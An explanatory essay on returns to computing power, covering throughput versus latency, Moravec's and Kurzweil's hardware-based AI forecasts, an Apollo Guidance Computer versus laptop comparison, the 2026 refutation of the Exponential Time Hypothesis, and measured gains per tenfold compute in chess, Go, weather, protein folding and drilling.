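# Does exponentially growing computing power bring proportional capability? Returns to computation and the limits on clock speed and parallel processing

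## Computing power, speed and capability: what is being compared

Computing power is the number of elementary operations, such as additions or comparisons, that a machine can perform per second. It has long grown exponentially, multiplying by the same factor over equal periods. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) estimated in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that the computation a given sum of money buys rose about a thousandfold between 1900 and 1940, and a millionfold between 1940 and 1980. Many forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) are based on this growth, on the reasoning that machines' abilities should increase with their computing power.

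The inference from growing computing power to growing capability holds only if more operations per second improve performance at the task in question, and the extra operations come in a form the task can use. People often use "faster computers" to refer to several different quantities, which have not all grown at the same rate.

### Transistors, cycles and operations

Moore's law, the best-known exponential trend in computing, describes the number of components on a chip. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed that this number was doubling every year, and in 1975 he lengthened the doubling time to two years. Most of these components are transistors, the tiny switches that make up a processor. Popular versions of the law are often about something else. Ed Felten's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* (Princeton CITP), for example, gives it as a rule of thumb that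 the speed and capacity of computers double every 18 months. Over fifty years, doubling every two years multiplies a quantity by about 34 million, while doubling every 18 months multiplies it by about ten billion.

Extra transistors do not by themselves make anything happen sooner. A regular pulse times a processor's steps, and the number of these cycles per second is the clock rate, in hertz. At 3 gigahertz (GHz), or three billion cycles per second, one cycle lasts a third of a billionth of a second. Processors also differ in how much they get done per cycle. Designers can spend transistors on circuits that perform several operations at once, or on a second complete processor on the same chip. Peak computing power is therefore a product:

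operations per second = processors × cycles per second × operations per cycle

A 3 GHz processor that completes four operations per cycle performs 12 billion operations per second. To reach 24 billion, a designer can double the clock rate, the work per cycle or the number of processors. All three changes give the same total, but the user's experience may differ depending on which one the designer chooses.

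### Throughput and latency

Throughput is the amount of work finished per unit of time. Latency is the delay between starting one operation or message and getting its result.

Suppose a job consists of squaring a number, then squaring the result, and so on for ten squarings. Each squaring needs the previous result, so the steps must run one after another, which is called serial computation. A machine that takes one second per squaring finishes a job in ten seconds, or six jobs a minute. Two such machines can work on different starting numbers at the same time, which is called parallel computation, and together they finish twelve jobs a minute. This doubles throughput, but each answer still takes ten seconds because no squaring can start until the previous one is finished. A single machine with twice the clock rate would also finish twelve jobs a minute, but it would produce each answer in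 five seconds.

One processor can always do the work of two that are half as fast by alternating between their jobs, but the two slower processors can replace the fast one only when the work can be divided.

Communication slows real machines further, since processors that share a job must exchange results and every exchange takes time. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, Moravec replied to the economist Robin Hanson (1998) by recalling a 1992 sabbatical on which he tried to fit a robot-mapping program onto a Connection Machine with 4,096 small processors. The program had to realign two grids of data repeatedly. He tried half a dozen arrangements, but communication delays limited the program to about 40 MIPS (million instructions per second), compared with 20 on the workstation on his desk. He concluded that two workstations would have been cheaper and more convenient.

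AI researchers also use "compute" to mean the total number of operations used for a task, such as training a model, rather than the rate at which they are performed. They usually count it in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single arithmetic step on numbers with a fractional part. A machine that performs 10^12 of these per second performs 8.64 × 10^16 in a day. Ten such machines could perform the same number in 2.4 hours, but only if the work can be divided evenly among them, which the total does not show.

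### Capability

Computing power and speed describe a machine, whereas capability is how well a system performs a stated task on a stated measure. Without both a task and a measure, "how much more capable?" has no numerical answer. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, compared computing power with results in five fields and needed four measures, which cannot be converted into one another. For chess and Go they used Elo ratings, which measure playing strength so that the difference between two ratings predicts the expected score. They used degrees of temperature for three-day weather forecasts, the success rate of drilling for oil exploration, and, for protein folding, a score from 0 to 100 for how well a simulated molecule matches the real one.

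Performance can fall even when computing power grows rapidly, if the task grows too. In Edge's *One Half a Manifesto*, Jaron Lanier described a laptop that took about an hour to index his files for searching. Ten years later he had a laptop that was faster in every dimension, but the indexing ran overnight. He attributed this partly to disks having grown faster than the connections to them, and partly to the fact that, for many procedures, doubling the size of the problem much more than doubles the work.

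### Three forms of return

Let C be computing power, P be performance on a chosen measure, and a and b be constants that depend on the task. Most relationships between C and P that people have proposed or measured take one of three simple forms.

If P is proportional to C, then P = aC, and a thousandfold rise in C brings a thousandfold rise in P. Work made up of independent tasks can behave this way. For example, each photograph can be resized independently of the rest, so a server with a thousand times the computing power will resize a thousand times as many per second, provided nothing else limits it.

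In a power law, P = aC^b, multiplying C by a fixed factor multiplies P by another fixed factor, which is smaller than the first when b is below 1. If b = 0.1, a thousandfold rise in computing power multiplies performance by 1,000^0.1, or about 2, and a tenfold gain in performance takes ten billion times the computing power. Lanier's point about growing problems leads to relations of this kind. If a procedure on n items takes n² operations, a thousandfold rise in computing power lets it handle about 32 times as many items in the same time, which is a power law with b = 0.5.

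In a logarithmic relation, P = a + b log C. With logarithms to base 10, each tenfold rise in C adds b to P, and a thousandfold rise adds 3b. Whether 3b is a large gain depends on the starting score, since it quadruples a score of b but adds only three per cent to a score of 100b. Thompson and colleagues illustrate the relation with a game that offers ten moves at each turn. Looking four turns ahead means examining 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means examining a million, so looking two turns further takes a hundred times as much work. For chess programs, they estimated a gain of 242 Elo points per tenfold increase in computing power, so a thousandfold increase would add about 726 points.

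| Relation | C rises tenfold | C rises a thousandfold | C doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional, P = aC | P × 10 | P × 1,000 | P doubles every two years |
| Power law, P = aC^0.1 | P × 1.26 | P × 2 | P doubles every twenty years |
| Logarithmic, P = a + b log C | P + b | P + 3b | P gains about 0.15b a year |

The last column matters most for forecasting. Both the power law and the logarithm give diminishing returns, but exponential growth in C produces slower exponential growth in P under a power law (about 3.5 per cent a year in the example) and only linear growth under a logarithm. Economists usually assume a power law when they model how inputs such as labour, machinery and computers produce output, but Thompson and colleagues found that steady gains had required exponentially growing computing power in all five fields they studied. Such gains look effortless while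 hardware gets cheaper at a matching rate. Once it stops getting cheaper, each further gain of b costs ten times as much as the one before.

Changing the measure can turn one form into another, so each of the three describes a task and a way of scoring it, not "intelligence" in general.

### Dates read off a hardware curve

Forecasters relied on hardware because its growth was steady enough to extrapolate. Moravec (1998) wrote in *Power and Presence*, "The arrival of intelligent machines is paced by the growth of computing ..." To estimate how much computing power would match a human brain, he started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs did comparable work. The retina makes about a million detections of edges and motion ten times a second, and a program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, or 10^9 instructions per second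 (1,000 MIPS) in total. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec scaled this figure up to 100 million MIPS. He expected home computers to reach that speed before 2030.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, estimated that the human brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, assuming 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in each connection. He tracked computing speed per unit of cost rather than transistor counts, and expected $1,000 to buy as much computing power as one human brain around 2023 and as all human brains around 2049.

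Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power is 200 times Moravec's, but that difference would delay the predicted date of matching the brain by less than eight years if computing power kept doubling about once a year, the rate both men thought it had reached by then. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recounted that his own estimate rose from 10^12 operations per second in the 1970s to 10^13 in the mid-1980s and 10^14 in the 1990s. With the last revision, his predicted date hardly moved, from 2020 or 2030 for a $10,000 computer to about 2030 for a $1,000 one.

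An error in the growth rate matters much more. Katja Grace (2017), of the research group AI Impacts, checked recent prices and found the data messy, but her two best sources both showed a slowdown. Computing had been getting ten times cheaper about every four years, and that was now taking about twelve. A 200-fold fall in price takes about nine years at the old rate and almost twenty-eight at the new one.

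These dates are for hardware, and critics replied that hardware is only one input. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research and Moravec's adviser, thought hardware had not even been the scarce input. He wrote in *Basic Questions* (2007) that the computers of 30 years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". Toby Walsh, in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), repeated the novelist Vernor Vinge's point that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, objected to Kurzweil's dates on similar grounds. According to AI Impacts' summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, he argued that the missing software would require a detailed science of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or something equivalent built from scratch.

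Kurzweil had already conceded that hardware capacity was "necessary but not sufficient", and he expected reverse engineering of the brain to supply the rest. The remaining disagreement is about whether better software tends to arrive when the hardware does. Moravec argued from history that it does. In his account, AI programs ran on machines of about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, and the field made little progress. After 1990 the power available to them doubled yearly, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and computers began to read text and recognise speech while robots drove across the country.

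Hanson objected that the sample consisted of fields many AI researchers had avoided because they thought processors were the bottleneck: chess, image analysis, and the recognition of speech and handwriting. Those researchers worked instead on problems where they thought the bottleneck was knowledge, and he argued that progress in chess was no guide to progress on those problems. The objection is a good one, and later events have not clearly settled it. McCarthy offered Go as a case of missing ideas. AlphaGo, which later mastered the game, used new ideas, but by the estimate of Thompson and colleagues it also had thousands of times the computing power of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997.

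Moravec maintained that computer power was "the pacing factor for AI", but he allowed that if a company gave its researchers far more of it, their work would speed up somewhat, "even if not in proportion to the power increase". Measurement can address how far out of proportion the gains are, by testing how much a further tenfold increase in computing power improves results on a stated task, by a stated measure. It also matters what form the increase can take. Clock rates almost stopped rising around 2005, with the end of Dennard scaling, the rule by which smaller transistors once ran faster at unchanged power per unit of chip area. The question is therefore whether a tenfold increase can still come as speed, which would finish a chain of dependent steps sooner, or only as more processors working side by side.

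## The Apollo Guidance Computer and the modern laptop

The MIT Instrumentation Laboratory designed the Apollo Guidance Computer, which steered the spacecraft that took astronauts to the Moon. Each landing mission carried two of the computers, one in the command module, which stayed in lunar orbit, and one in the lunar module, which landed. People often compare the computer with a modern laptop or phone to show how far computing has come. The laptop is millions of times faster, but few people would call it millions of times as useful.

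### Clock rate, operations and memory

In *MIT's Role in Project Apollo* (1972), Eldon Hall, the computer's principal designer, gives the figures for the version that flew with crews. The computer's oscillator ran at 2.048 MHz, and one addition took 23.4 microseconds, or 48 ticks, which allowed about 43,000 additions per second. Each word of memory held 15 bits plus a sixteenth for checking errors. The computer had 2,048 words (4 kilobytes) of erasable memory for data and 36,864 words (72 kilobytes) of fixed memory, which workers wired by hand and no program could change.

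The laptop in this comparison is the 14-inch MacBook Pro with the M6 chip, which went on sale in late 2026. Apple's *MacBook Pro Technical Specifications* list 12 general-purpose processors, called cores, a graphics processor with 12 cores, and at least 16 gigabytes of memory. Apple does not publish clock rates, but Cnews.cz's *Jaký je nejnovější procesor Applu*, citing a test of the same chip in a desktop Mac, gives 4.78 GHz for the two fastest cores and about 1.7 GHz for the graphics processor.

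Most of the laptop's arithmetic capacity is in the graphics processor. Low End Mac's *Apple Silicon* lists 5,120 arithmetic units in the 40 graphics cores of a related chip, the M5 Max, or 128 per core. If the M6 has the same number per core, its 12 cores have 1,536 units. Each unit can multiply and add in one cycle, which counts as two operations, so the peak at 1.7 GHz is about 5.2 trillion operations per second (1,536 × 2 × 1.7 billion).

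| | Apollo Guidance Computer | MacBook Pro (M6) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock rate | 2.048 MHz | 4.78 GHz | 2,300 |
| Additions per second, each needing the last result | 43,000 | 4.8 billion (one core, one per cycle) | 110,000 |
| Peak operations per second | 43,000 | 5.2 trillion (graphics processor) | 120 million |
| Rewritable memory | 4 kilobytes | 16 gigabytes | 4 million |
| Program storage | 72 kilobytes | 1 terabyte | 14 million |

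The ratio of 120 million is the product of three factors. The graphics processor's clock runs 830 times as fast as the Apollo oscillator. Each arithmetic unit can start a new operation every cycle, whereas the Apollo computer needed 48 cycles for an addition. The remaining factor of 3,072 comes from parallel hardware, almost none of which a serial computation can use. The laptop would therefore finish a chain of dependent additions about 110,000 times as fast as the Apollo computer, which is roughly a thousandth of the full ratio.

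The general-purpose cores show a milder version of the same gap. Engadget's *MacBook Pro M6 review* reports Geekbench 6 scores of 4,458 for one core and 19,077 for all 12, so twelve cores did a little over four times the work of one. There are three kinds of core, and most of the 12 are slower than the one that sets the single-core score.

These ratios are approximate. Real programs rarely reach peak speed. *Apple vs. Oranges* (2025) measured 2.9 trillion operations per second on the graphics processor of an older chip, the M4, which was 63 per cent of its theoretical maximum. At that fraction of its peak, the M6 would be about 77 million times as fast as the Apollo computer. But the laptop's figure is for 32-bit numbers, while the Apollo figure is for 15-bit ones. The Apollo computer took 35.1 microseconds to add double-length numbers, and using that time raises the peak ratio to 180 million.

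### Landing with 43,000 additions per second

The Apollo computer had a narrow job. Don Eyles, who wrote part of the landing software, explains in *Tales from the Lunar Module Guidance Computer* (2004) that the main landing program ran once every two seconds. It read the accelerometers, updated the spacecraft's position and velocity, calculated the required acceleration, and then set the throttle, the direction of thrust and the astronauts' displays. The computer could do about 85,000 additions in two seconds.

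The equations were compact enough to fit. Allan Klumpp designed the guidance to bring the spacecraft to a target position, velocity and acceleration together. Let r and v be the present position and velocity, let r_T, v_T and a_T be the targets, and let t be the time left. The core of the method is then one formula for the acceleration to aim for now:

a = a_T + 12(r_T − r)/t² − 6(v_T + v)/t

If acceleration varies as a quadratic over the remaining time, this starting value leads to all three targets. Evaluating the formula in three directions takes about twenty additions and multiplications. The computer then accounted for lunar gravity to find the thrust. It repeated the calculation every two seconds with new measurements, so it could correct small errors as it went.

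The Apollo Guidance Computer also had to run the autopilot, the radar and the keyboard at nearly the same time. Hal Laning of the Instrumentation Laboratory divided the software into jobs with priorities rather than giving each function a fixed slice of time, a system that breaks down as soon as any function overruns its slice. The computer always ran the waiting job with the highest priority and suspended any lower one. To hold the intermediate results of suspended jobs, Laning provided eight sets of 12 words of memory each, and five larger areas of 43 words each for jobs that worked with vectors.

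Other machines and people did much of the remaining work. Mainframe computers in Houston calculated trajectories from tracking data, and Hall records that ground control could bring the command module home if its guidance system failed. The lunar module carried a second, smaller computer for aborting a landing. The main computer's software used landing-radar measurements only after the crew and Houston approved them, and the commander chose where to land by looking out of the window.

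### The Apollo 11 program alarms

About five minutes into the descent engine's burn on 20 July 1969, the lunar module's computer displayed alarm 1202, which meant that it had more work than it could finish in time. The cause was a second radar, needed only for rejoining the command module. An old mismatch between two electrical supplies made the radar's electronics send the computer meaningless counting pulses, up to 6,400 per second for each of two antenna angles. Each pulse took 11.7 microseconds to process, so the pulses could take up 2 × 6,400 × 11.7 microseconds of every second, or 15 per cent of the computer's time. Eyles and his colleagues put the actual loss at about 13 per cent.

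In normal operation the landing programs left about 13 per cent of the computer's time free at this stage. That fell to 10 per cent or less when Buzz Aldrin called up a display comparing the altitude measured by radar with the computer's estimate. Total demand was now about 103 per cent of the time available.

The main landing job was long and had a low priority, so it failed to finish. The computer scheduled a new copy of it every two seconds, and each unfinished copy occupied a set of memory words. When the sets ran out, the software raised the alarm and restarted itself. Each restart kept the newest copy of the landing job and discarded the older ones. It also discarded anything the programmers had not marked as essential, including Aldrin's display. After two alarms, the restarts had removed enough work to stop the problem.

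The overload came back in the next phase, when the software also had to let the commander move the landing site. Three more alarms came within about 40 seconds. The restarts still cleared the backlog, but the computer had no optional work left to drop. In Houston, Steve Bales, a 26-year-old guidance officer, judged each time that the landing could continue. Neil Armstrong then took manual control of the spacecraft's attitude to fly past a field of boulders, which also reduced the computer's workload. He landed more than two minutes later without another alarm.

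The scheduler deserves much of the credit it usually gets, since a system of fixed time slices would probably have failed outright. But Armstrong ended the overload in the final phase by deciding to fly manually, and he said afterwards that dealing with the alarms had kept the crew from studying the landing area.

### Why the extra speed buys less than its ratio

The computer was loaded to 103 per cent of its capacity, so a machine a tenth faster would have had time for all its work despite the stray pulses. Landing guidance fails below a certain level of computing power, but extra power above that level adds little. Running the same program on a machine a thousand times faster would not have made the landing any gentler. The engineers found the same with memory. Early in 1969 someone proposed expanding the erasable memory from 2,048 words to about 16,000, but Hall reports that the project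 rejected the idea because nobody could justify the change.

Computers are already more than fast enough for much everyday work. FutureFive's *Hands-on review* (2026) found that browsing and editing documents were already responsive on the M6 laptop's predecessor. Engadget's reviewer described the new machine in use as "Faster, but not noticeably". When someone types five letters a second, a 4.78 GHz core has almost a billion cycles between keystrokes, and doubling that number would not make the letters appear noticeably sooner.

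A task's threshold depends on how people specify the task, though, and people with spare computing power tend to specify harder tasks. After Apollo 11, the programmers found a way to let the two-second cycle run longer when necessary. That made room for new features, and they wrote a version of the final landing program that responded to the pilot every quarter of a second. In simulators it allowed very precise landings. NASA never flew it, because few missions remained and managers did not want major changes to the landing software.

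Limits outside the computer also restrict what faster computing can achieve. The first phase of the descent lasted about eight minutes because an engine with 9,870 pounds of thrust needed that long to slow the spacecraft from orbital speed. A faster computer could not have shortened it or corrected an outdated figure in the engine's specification. The specification put the engine's delay in responding to the throttle at 0.3 seconds, but engineers had since improved the engine, and the true delay was about 0.075 seconds. Eyles had happened to allow for only 0.2 seconds, which left the throttle barely stable. Klumpp's later analysis indicated that allowing for the specified 0.3 seconds would have made the throttle swing between minimum and maximum thrust, and Eyles believes the crew would then have had to abort. The crew also waited about half a minute after the first alarm for Houston's permission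 to continue, long enough for the computer to do more than a million additions.

In other cases software uses up the gain. In 1995 the computer scientist Niklaus Wirth popularised the observation, now known as Wirth's law, that software gets slower faster than hardware gets faster. It is false as a universal rule, since some tasks have sped up, but it holds for others. In 2017 the programmer Dan Luu used a camera to time the delay between pressing a key and seeing the letter on the screen. An Apple IIe from 1983, with a clock rate of about 1 MHz, took about 30 milliseconds. A 2014 MacBook Pro running at 2.6 GHz took about 100 milliseconds. Keyboards and screens account for part of that delay, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of software, but the MacBook responded more slowly despite a clock rate thousands of times higher. Jaron Lanier's overnight indexing is a similar case, though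 the amount of data had also grown.

Some of this overhead exists for convenience, and even the Apollo programmers gave up speed for it. They wrote much of the navigation in a special language that handled vectors and double-length numbers and kept programs short. But it was slow. Eyles gives about 5 milliseconds for one vector cross product, a standard operation in navigation. That calculation needs six double-length multiplications, which would take a little over 1 millisecond if each required four of the machine's ordinary multiplications. The language itself took up much of the remaining time. The programmers used it where they could tolerate the delay and wrote the most urgent parts in the machine's own instructions.

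A laptop uses far more computation for convenience than the Apollo computer did. The Apollo display showed a few rows of digits and some warning lights, and astronauts entered commands as two-digit codes. The MacBook's screen has 5.9 million dots and can redraw them 120 times per second, or about 710 million dots per second. At one addition per dot, updating the picture at that rate would take about 17,000 Apollo computers working together. The user gets windows, photographs, readable text and the ability to switch between thousands of unrelated programs, but none of this improves a lunar landing calculation.

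The extra computing power lets the laptop do things that no Apollo computer could have done, however cleverly someone programmed it. One colour picture the size of the MacBook's screen takes about 18 megabytes, more than 4,000 times the Apollo computer's erasable memory. The Apollo computer would need almost four years to do what the laptop's graphics processor does in one second at its peak, so it could not run a video call or a modern game. A ratio of results on one old task leaves out these new tasks, so it understates the gain. That does not make the true gain 120 million, since results on different tasks have no common unit.

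Tasks limited by computing power still benefit from new hardware. Tom's Guide's *Apple MacBook Pro M6 just unveiled with 30% faster graphics* reports a video conversion that took 3 minutes 31 seconds on an M5 laptop and 2 minutes 45 seconds on a desktop Mac with the M6. The upgrade saved 46 seconds on this task, though a reviewer could not notice it while writing.

### Cheaper computing and slower productivity growth

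Economists face a larger version of this puzzle, because productivity, the output an economy gets from inputs such as hours of work, has grown more slowly in many countries since the mid-2000s even though businesses have adopted much digital technology. One possible explanation is that computing began improving more slowly. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, tested this by matching processors' scores on standard benchmarks with their prices from 2000 to 2022.

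The annual rates given here are converted from the reported logarithmic rates. Averaged over four benchmarks, the cost of a given amount of computing on general-purpose processors fell by about 36 per cent a year from 2000 to 2005, 19 per cent a year from 2005 to 2015, and 3 per cent a year after that. On graphics processors it fell by about 28 per cent a year from 2006 to 2015 and 17 per cent a year afterwards. Over the whole period, the cost of computing on general-purpose processors fell almost a thousandfold on benchmarks that measured throughput, but only a little more than tenfold on those that measured speed on a single task.

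Coyle and Hampton conclude that computing power is not holding productivity back. Computing kept getting cheaper while productivity growth slowed, and they date the main slowdown in computing to about 2015, a decade too late to explain the productivity slowdown. They think the obstacle is more likely to lie in what firms need alongside computers, such as skills, reorganisation and further investment.

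The study's own estimates make the timing less clear than that, because on three of the four benchmarks the fall in general-purpose processor costs also slowed significantly after 2005, just when productivity growth weakened. Still, a cost that falls by 19 per cent a year halves in a little over three years, which hardly suggests a shortage of computing power. The case for skills and organisation is weaker, because it rests mainly on ruling out computing costs, and the study measures neither skills nor organisation. National productivity figures also combine tasks that passed their thresholds long ago with tasks that would still benefit from more computing power, so they cannot show what another tenfold increase would do for any one task.

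## What a tenfold faster computer buys in chess, Go, weather forecasting and other fields

A computer that runs ten times as fast can rarely solve problems ten times as large in the same time, because for most procedures the number of steps grows faster than the size of the problem. Solving a larger problem may also improve the result less than proportionally. For example, a weather model with a grid twice as fine does not halve the error in tomorrow's temperature. Simple algebra gives the problem size that a faster computer can handle with a known procedure, but the improvement in results has to be measured.

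### Problem size and speed

Suppose a procedure takes n^k steps on a problem of size n. A computer twice as fast can take 2n^k steps in the same time, so it can handle a problem of size m, where m^k = 2n^k, or m = 2^(1/k) × n. Doubling the speed doubles the problem size when k is 1, but raises it by only 41 per cent when k is 2 and 26 per cent when k is 3.

If the procedure takes 2^n steps for n items, a computer twice as fast can take 2 × 2^n = 2^(n+1) steps in the same time, which is enough for n + 1 items. Doubling the speed adds one item, whether the problem had ten items or ten thousand.

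| Steps for size n | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | From size 100, a thousand times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | size × 2 | size × 10 | 100,000 |
| n² | size × 1.41 | size × 3.2 | about 3,160 |
| n³ | size × 1.26 | size × 2.2 | 1,000 |
| 1.307^n | size + 2.6 | size + 8.6 | about 126 |
| 2^n | size + 1 | size + 3.3 | about 110 |

Computer scientists call an algorithm polynomial if its running time grows like n² or n³, and exponential if it grows like 2^n. A faster computer multiplies the size of problem that a polynomial algorithm can solve in a given time, but only adds to the size that an exponential one can solve. Lowering the base from 2 to 1.307 increases the amount added, but a faster computer still only adds to the size.

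### Game trees and weather grids

The number of ways a game can go grows exponentially with the number of turns a player looks ahead. If a player can choose among b moves at every turn, the next d turns can go b^d ways, so a computer F times as fast can look log F / log b turns further ahead in the same time. A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves and a typical Go position about 250. A tenfold faster computer would therefore let a program that examines every possibility look about 0.65 of a turn further ahead in chess and 0.42 of a turn further in Go.

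Good chess programs use alpha-beta pruning to examine far fewer positions than a full search would. The program abandons a line of play as soon as it finds a reply that makes the line worse than an alternative it has already found. If it tries the best moves first, this cuts the number of final positions from b^d to roughly 2b^(d/2), where b is the number of moves available each turn and d is the number of turns searched. Looking eight turns ahead in chess then takes about 3 million positions instead of 2.3 trillion. At 200 million positions per second, Deep Blue would have needed 0.015 seconds for the pruned search and about three hours for the full one. With the best pruning, each tenfold increase in speed lets a program look another 1.3 turns ahead, twice the gain without pruning. If each further turn is worth about the same number of rating points, a program's rating will rise with the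 logarithm of its computing power.

A faster computer doesn't improve the results of a program that always does the same calculation. Thompson and colleagues recount that Alan Turing's chess algorithm, which looked two moves ahead, took 15 to 30 minutes per move to work out by hand. A computer of 2017 would choose the same moves at least 180,000 times as fast, in less than five milliseconds each.

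The computation a weather model needs grows polynomially with its resolution. The model divides the atmosphere into cells and calculates how the air in each cell changes over a series of short time steps. Halving the distance between grid points in all three directions gives 2³ = 8 times as many cells, the eightfold increase in computation that Thompson and colleagues use. A finer grid usually needs shorter time steps as well, because the calculation becomes unstable if air or waves can cross more than about one cell in a step. Halving the time step too raises the increase to 16 times. A tenfold faster computer can make the grid about 2.2 times finer if halving the spacing takes 8 times the computation, or 1.8 times finer if it takes 16 times.

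The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts reduced its grid spacing from 210 kilometres in 1979 to 9 kilometres in 2016. A grid 23 times finer in every direction takes about 13,000 times the computation, or about 300,000 times if the time steps are shortened in proportion. Weather researchers would like a spacing of 1 kilometre, 200 vertical levels and 100 variables, which would require a further increase in computing power of about 2,000 times. Forecasters also run a model many times from slightly different starting conditions to see how much the results vary, which can multiply the computation by 50 to 100 without making the grid finer.

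### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Theorists long suspected that some problems take exponential time to solve by any method. The standard example is 3-SAT. The input is a list of conditions on n true-or-false variables, and each condition joins at most three of them with "or", as in "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to decide whether some assignment of values meets every condition. Trying all the assignments takes up to 2^n attempts. Until October 2026 the best proved bound was about 1.307^n steps, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, an entry in an online list of open problems. At that bound, each doubling of computer speed allows about 2.6 more variables in the same time.

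Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured in 1999 that such improvements have a limit. Under their Exponential Time Hypothesis, there is a constant ε above zero such that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(εn) steps. A better algorithm might add five or fifty variables per doubling of computing power, but no algorithm could keep adding more than about 1/ε as problems grew.

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an AI-generated refutation. Lance Fortnow treated it as the week's big news in "The Exponential Time Refutation", a post on Fortnow and Gasarch's blog *Computational Complexity* (2026). The title of Anthropic's paper, "A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT", uses a notation for an exponent that grows more slowly than n, so that the exponent divided by n shrinks towards zero. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running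 time of both algorithms as

2^(O(n log log n / √(log n)))

where the O stands for an unspecified constant factor. Doubling the speed then adds about √(log n) / log log n variables, divided by that constant. If the constant were 1, and with logarithms to base 2, a doubling would add 1.5 variables at n = 2^100, 7.5 at n = 2^10,000 and 50 at n = 2^1,000,000. The number eventually passes any fixed limit, which the hypothesis had ruled out, but it rises extraordinarily slowly.

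The new algorithms are of no use on any formula that people could write down. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated how large a problem must be before Anthropic's method, judged by its proved running time, is faster than the best older methods. For counting solutions when there are as many conditions as variables, the crossover was at 2^33,858 conditions, and improvements to the algorithm lowered it to about 2^420. The observable universe contains roughly 2^266 atoms. For 3-SAT in general, even the improved crossover is at about 2^(8.6 billion) variables, and OpenAI's algorithm has even larger crossovers. According to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026), Anthropic's own paper states that the result has no bearing on solving formulas in practice. Ryan Williams of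 MIT, who had long doubted the hypothesis, told AFP in *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) that it was "still a theoretical result", but that it opened the possibility of much more efficient computing in many settings.

Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* (2026) points out that the algorithms also do not settle whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, including 3-SAT, can also be solved in polynomial time. A polynomial-time method would move 3-SAT from the bottom rows of the table to the top ones, where faster computers multiply the solvable size. Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*, noticed that P versus NP was missing from the hundreds of results OpenAI had released earlier in October, "surely not for lack of trying".

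Brunner and colleagues argue that the theory of hard problems needs surprisingly little revision. Researchers had used the Exponential Time Hypothesis to show that hundreds of other problems were hard. Most of those results still hold in slightly weaker form if an older conjecture is true. This conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, rules out solving 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any ε above zero. An algorithm taking 2^(√n) steps would disprove it. With such an algorithm, a computer that could handle 10,000 variables could handle about 200 more if its speed doubled. If the older conjecture is true, no such algorithm exists, and returns to speed on the hardest cases of 3-SAT stay close to what they were before October.

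### Why hard problems need not limit useful results

Some writers have concluded from results like these that AI will face the same limits as everyone else, however much computing power it has. The technologist Ramez Naam gave the example of chemistry. A dollar bought trillions of times more computing power than in the 1950s, but simulating molecules was still difficult because the computation needed rises so steeply with their size.

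Gwern Branwen's *Complexity no Bar to AI* replies to this argument. Branwen's main objection is that the theorems concern exact answers to the worst possible cases, while practical work seldom needs exact answers or involves the worst cases. The travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities, is as hard in theory as 3-SAT. Researchers have nevertheless found the exact shortest route for a case with 85,900 cities. By 2007 they had also found a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest possible length. A delivery company would hardly notice so small a difference, but eliminating it might take an enormous amount of computation. Programs for 3-SAT similarly handle practical cases with millions of variables and conditions, because those cases have structure that the worst ones lack.

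People can also change the problem. A warehouse robot that navigates badly does much better with barcodes on the floor. Branwen points out that chess and Go are hard in the theorists' sense, yet programs beat the world champions at both without solving either game, because they only had to play better than a person.

Branwen adds that two machines facing the same theoretical limit can differ greatly in speed, and that a powerful AI could acquire thousands or millions of times more hardware. This part of the case is weaker for problems whose running time really does grow exponentially. In the same amount of time, a machine with a million times more computing power can solve a problem 100 times larger if running time grows as n³, but only 20 items larger if it grows as 2^n. Branwen's argument therefore depends mainly on finding approximations and exploitable structure, which vary from one task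 to the next. Worst-case theory doesn't quantify how much an approximate answer improves with ten times the computing power.

### Measured returns in five fields

Thompson and colleagues collected records of performance and computing power in their five fields. For chess they had 31 observations, from Alex Bernstein's program of 1957 to the world computer championship of 2019, and for Go they had 104 from 1990 onwards. The weather data came from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and included 22 observations for three-day temperature forecasts. For protein folding they compared the scores, out of 100, of five programs from an international competition. For oil they used data on BP's exploratory offshore wells, sorted into 33 groups by year and depth.

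In each field they fitted a straight line between performance and the base-10 logarithm of computing power, so the slope is the average gain associated with a tenfold increase in computing power. They also calculated how much of the variation in performance the line accounted for. As a check, they repeated the analysis on the changes from one observation to the next, which removes any steady trend that the two quantities share.

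| Field | Gain per tenfold rise | Variation explained | Gain per tenfold rise, using changes | Variation explained, using changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 93 Elo points | 3% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 209 Elo points | 24% |
| Three-day temperature forecast | 0.33°F less error | 94% | 0.21°F less error | 37% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points | 87% | 7.5 points | 95% |
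| BP's drilling success | 43 percentage points | 85% | 22 percentage points | 18% |

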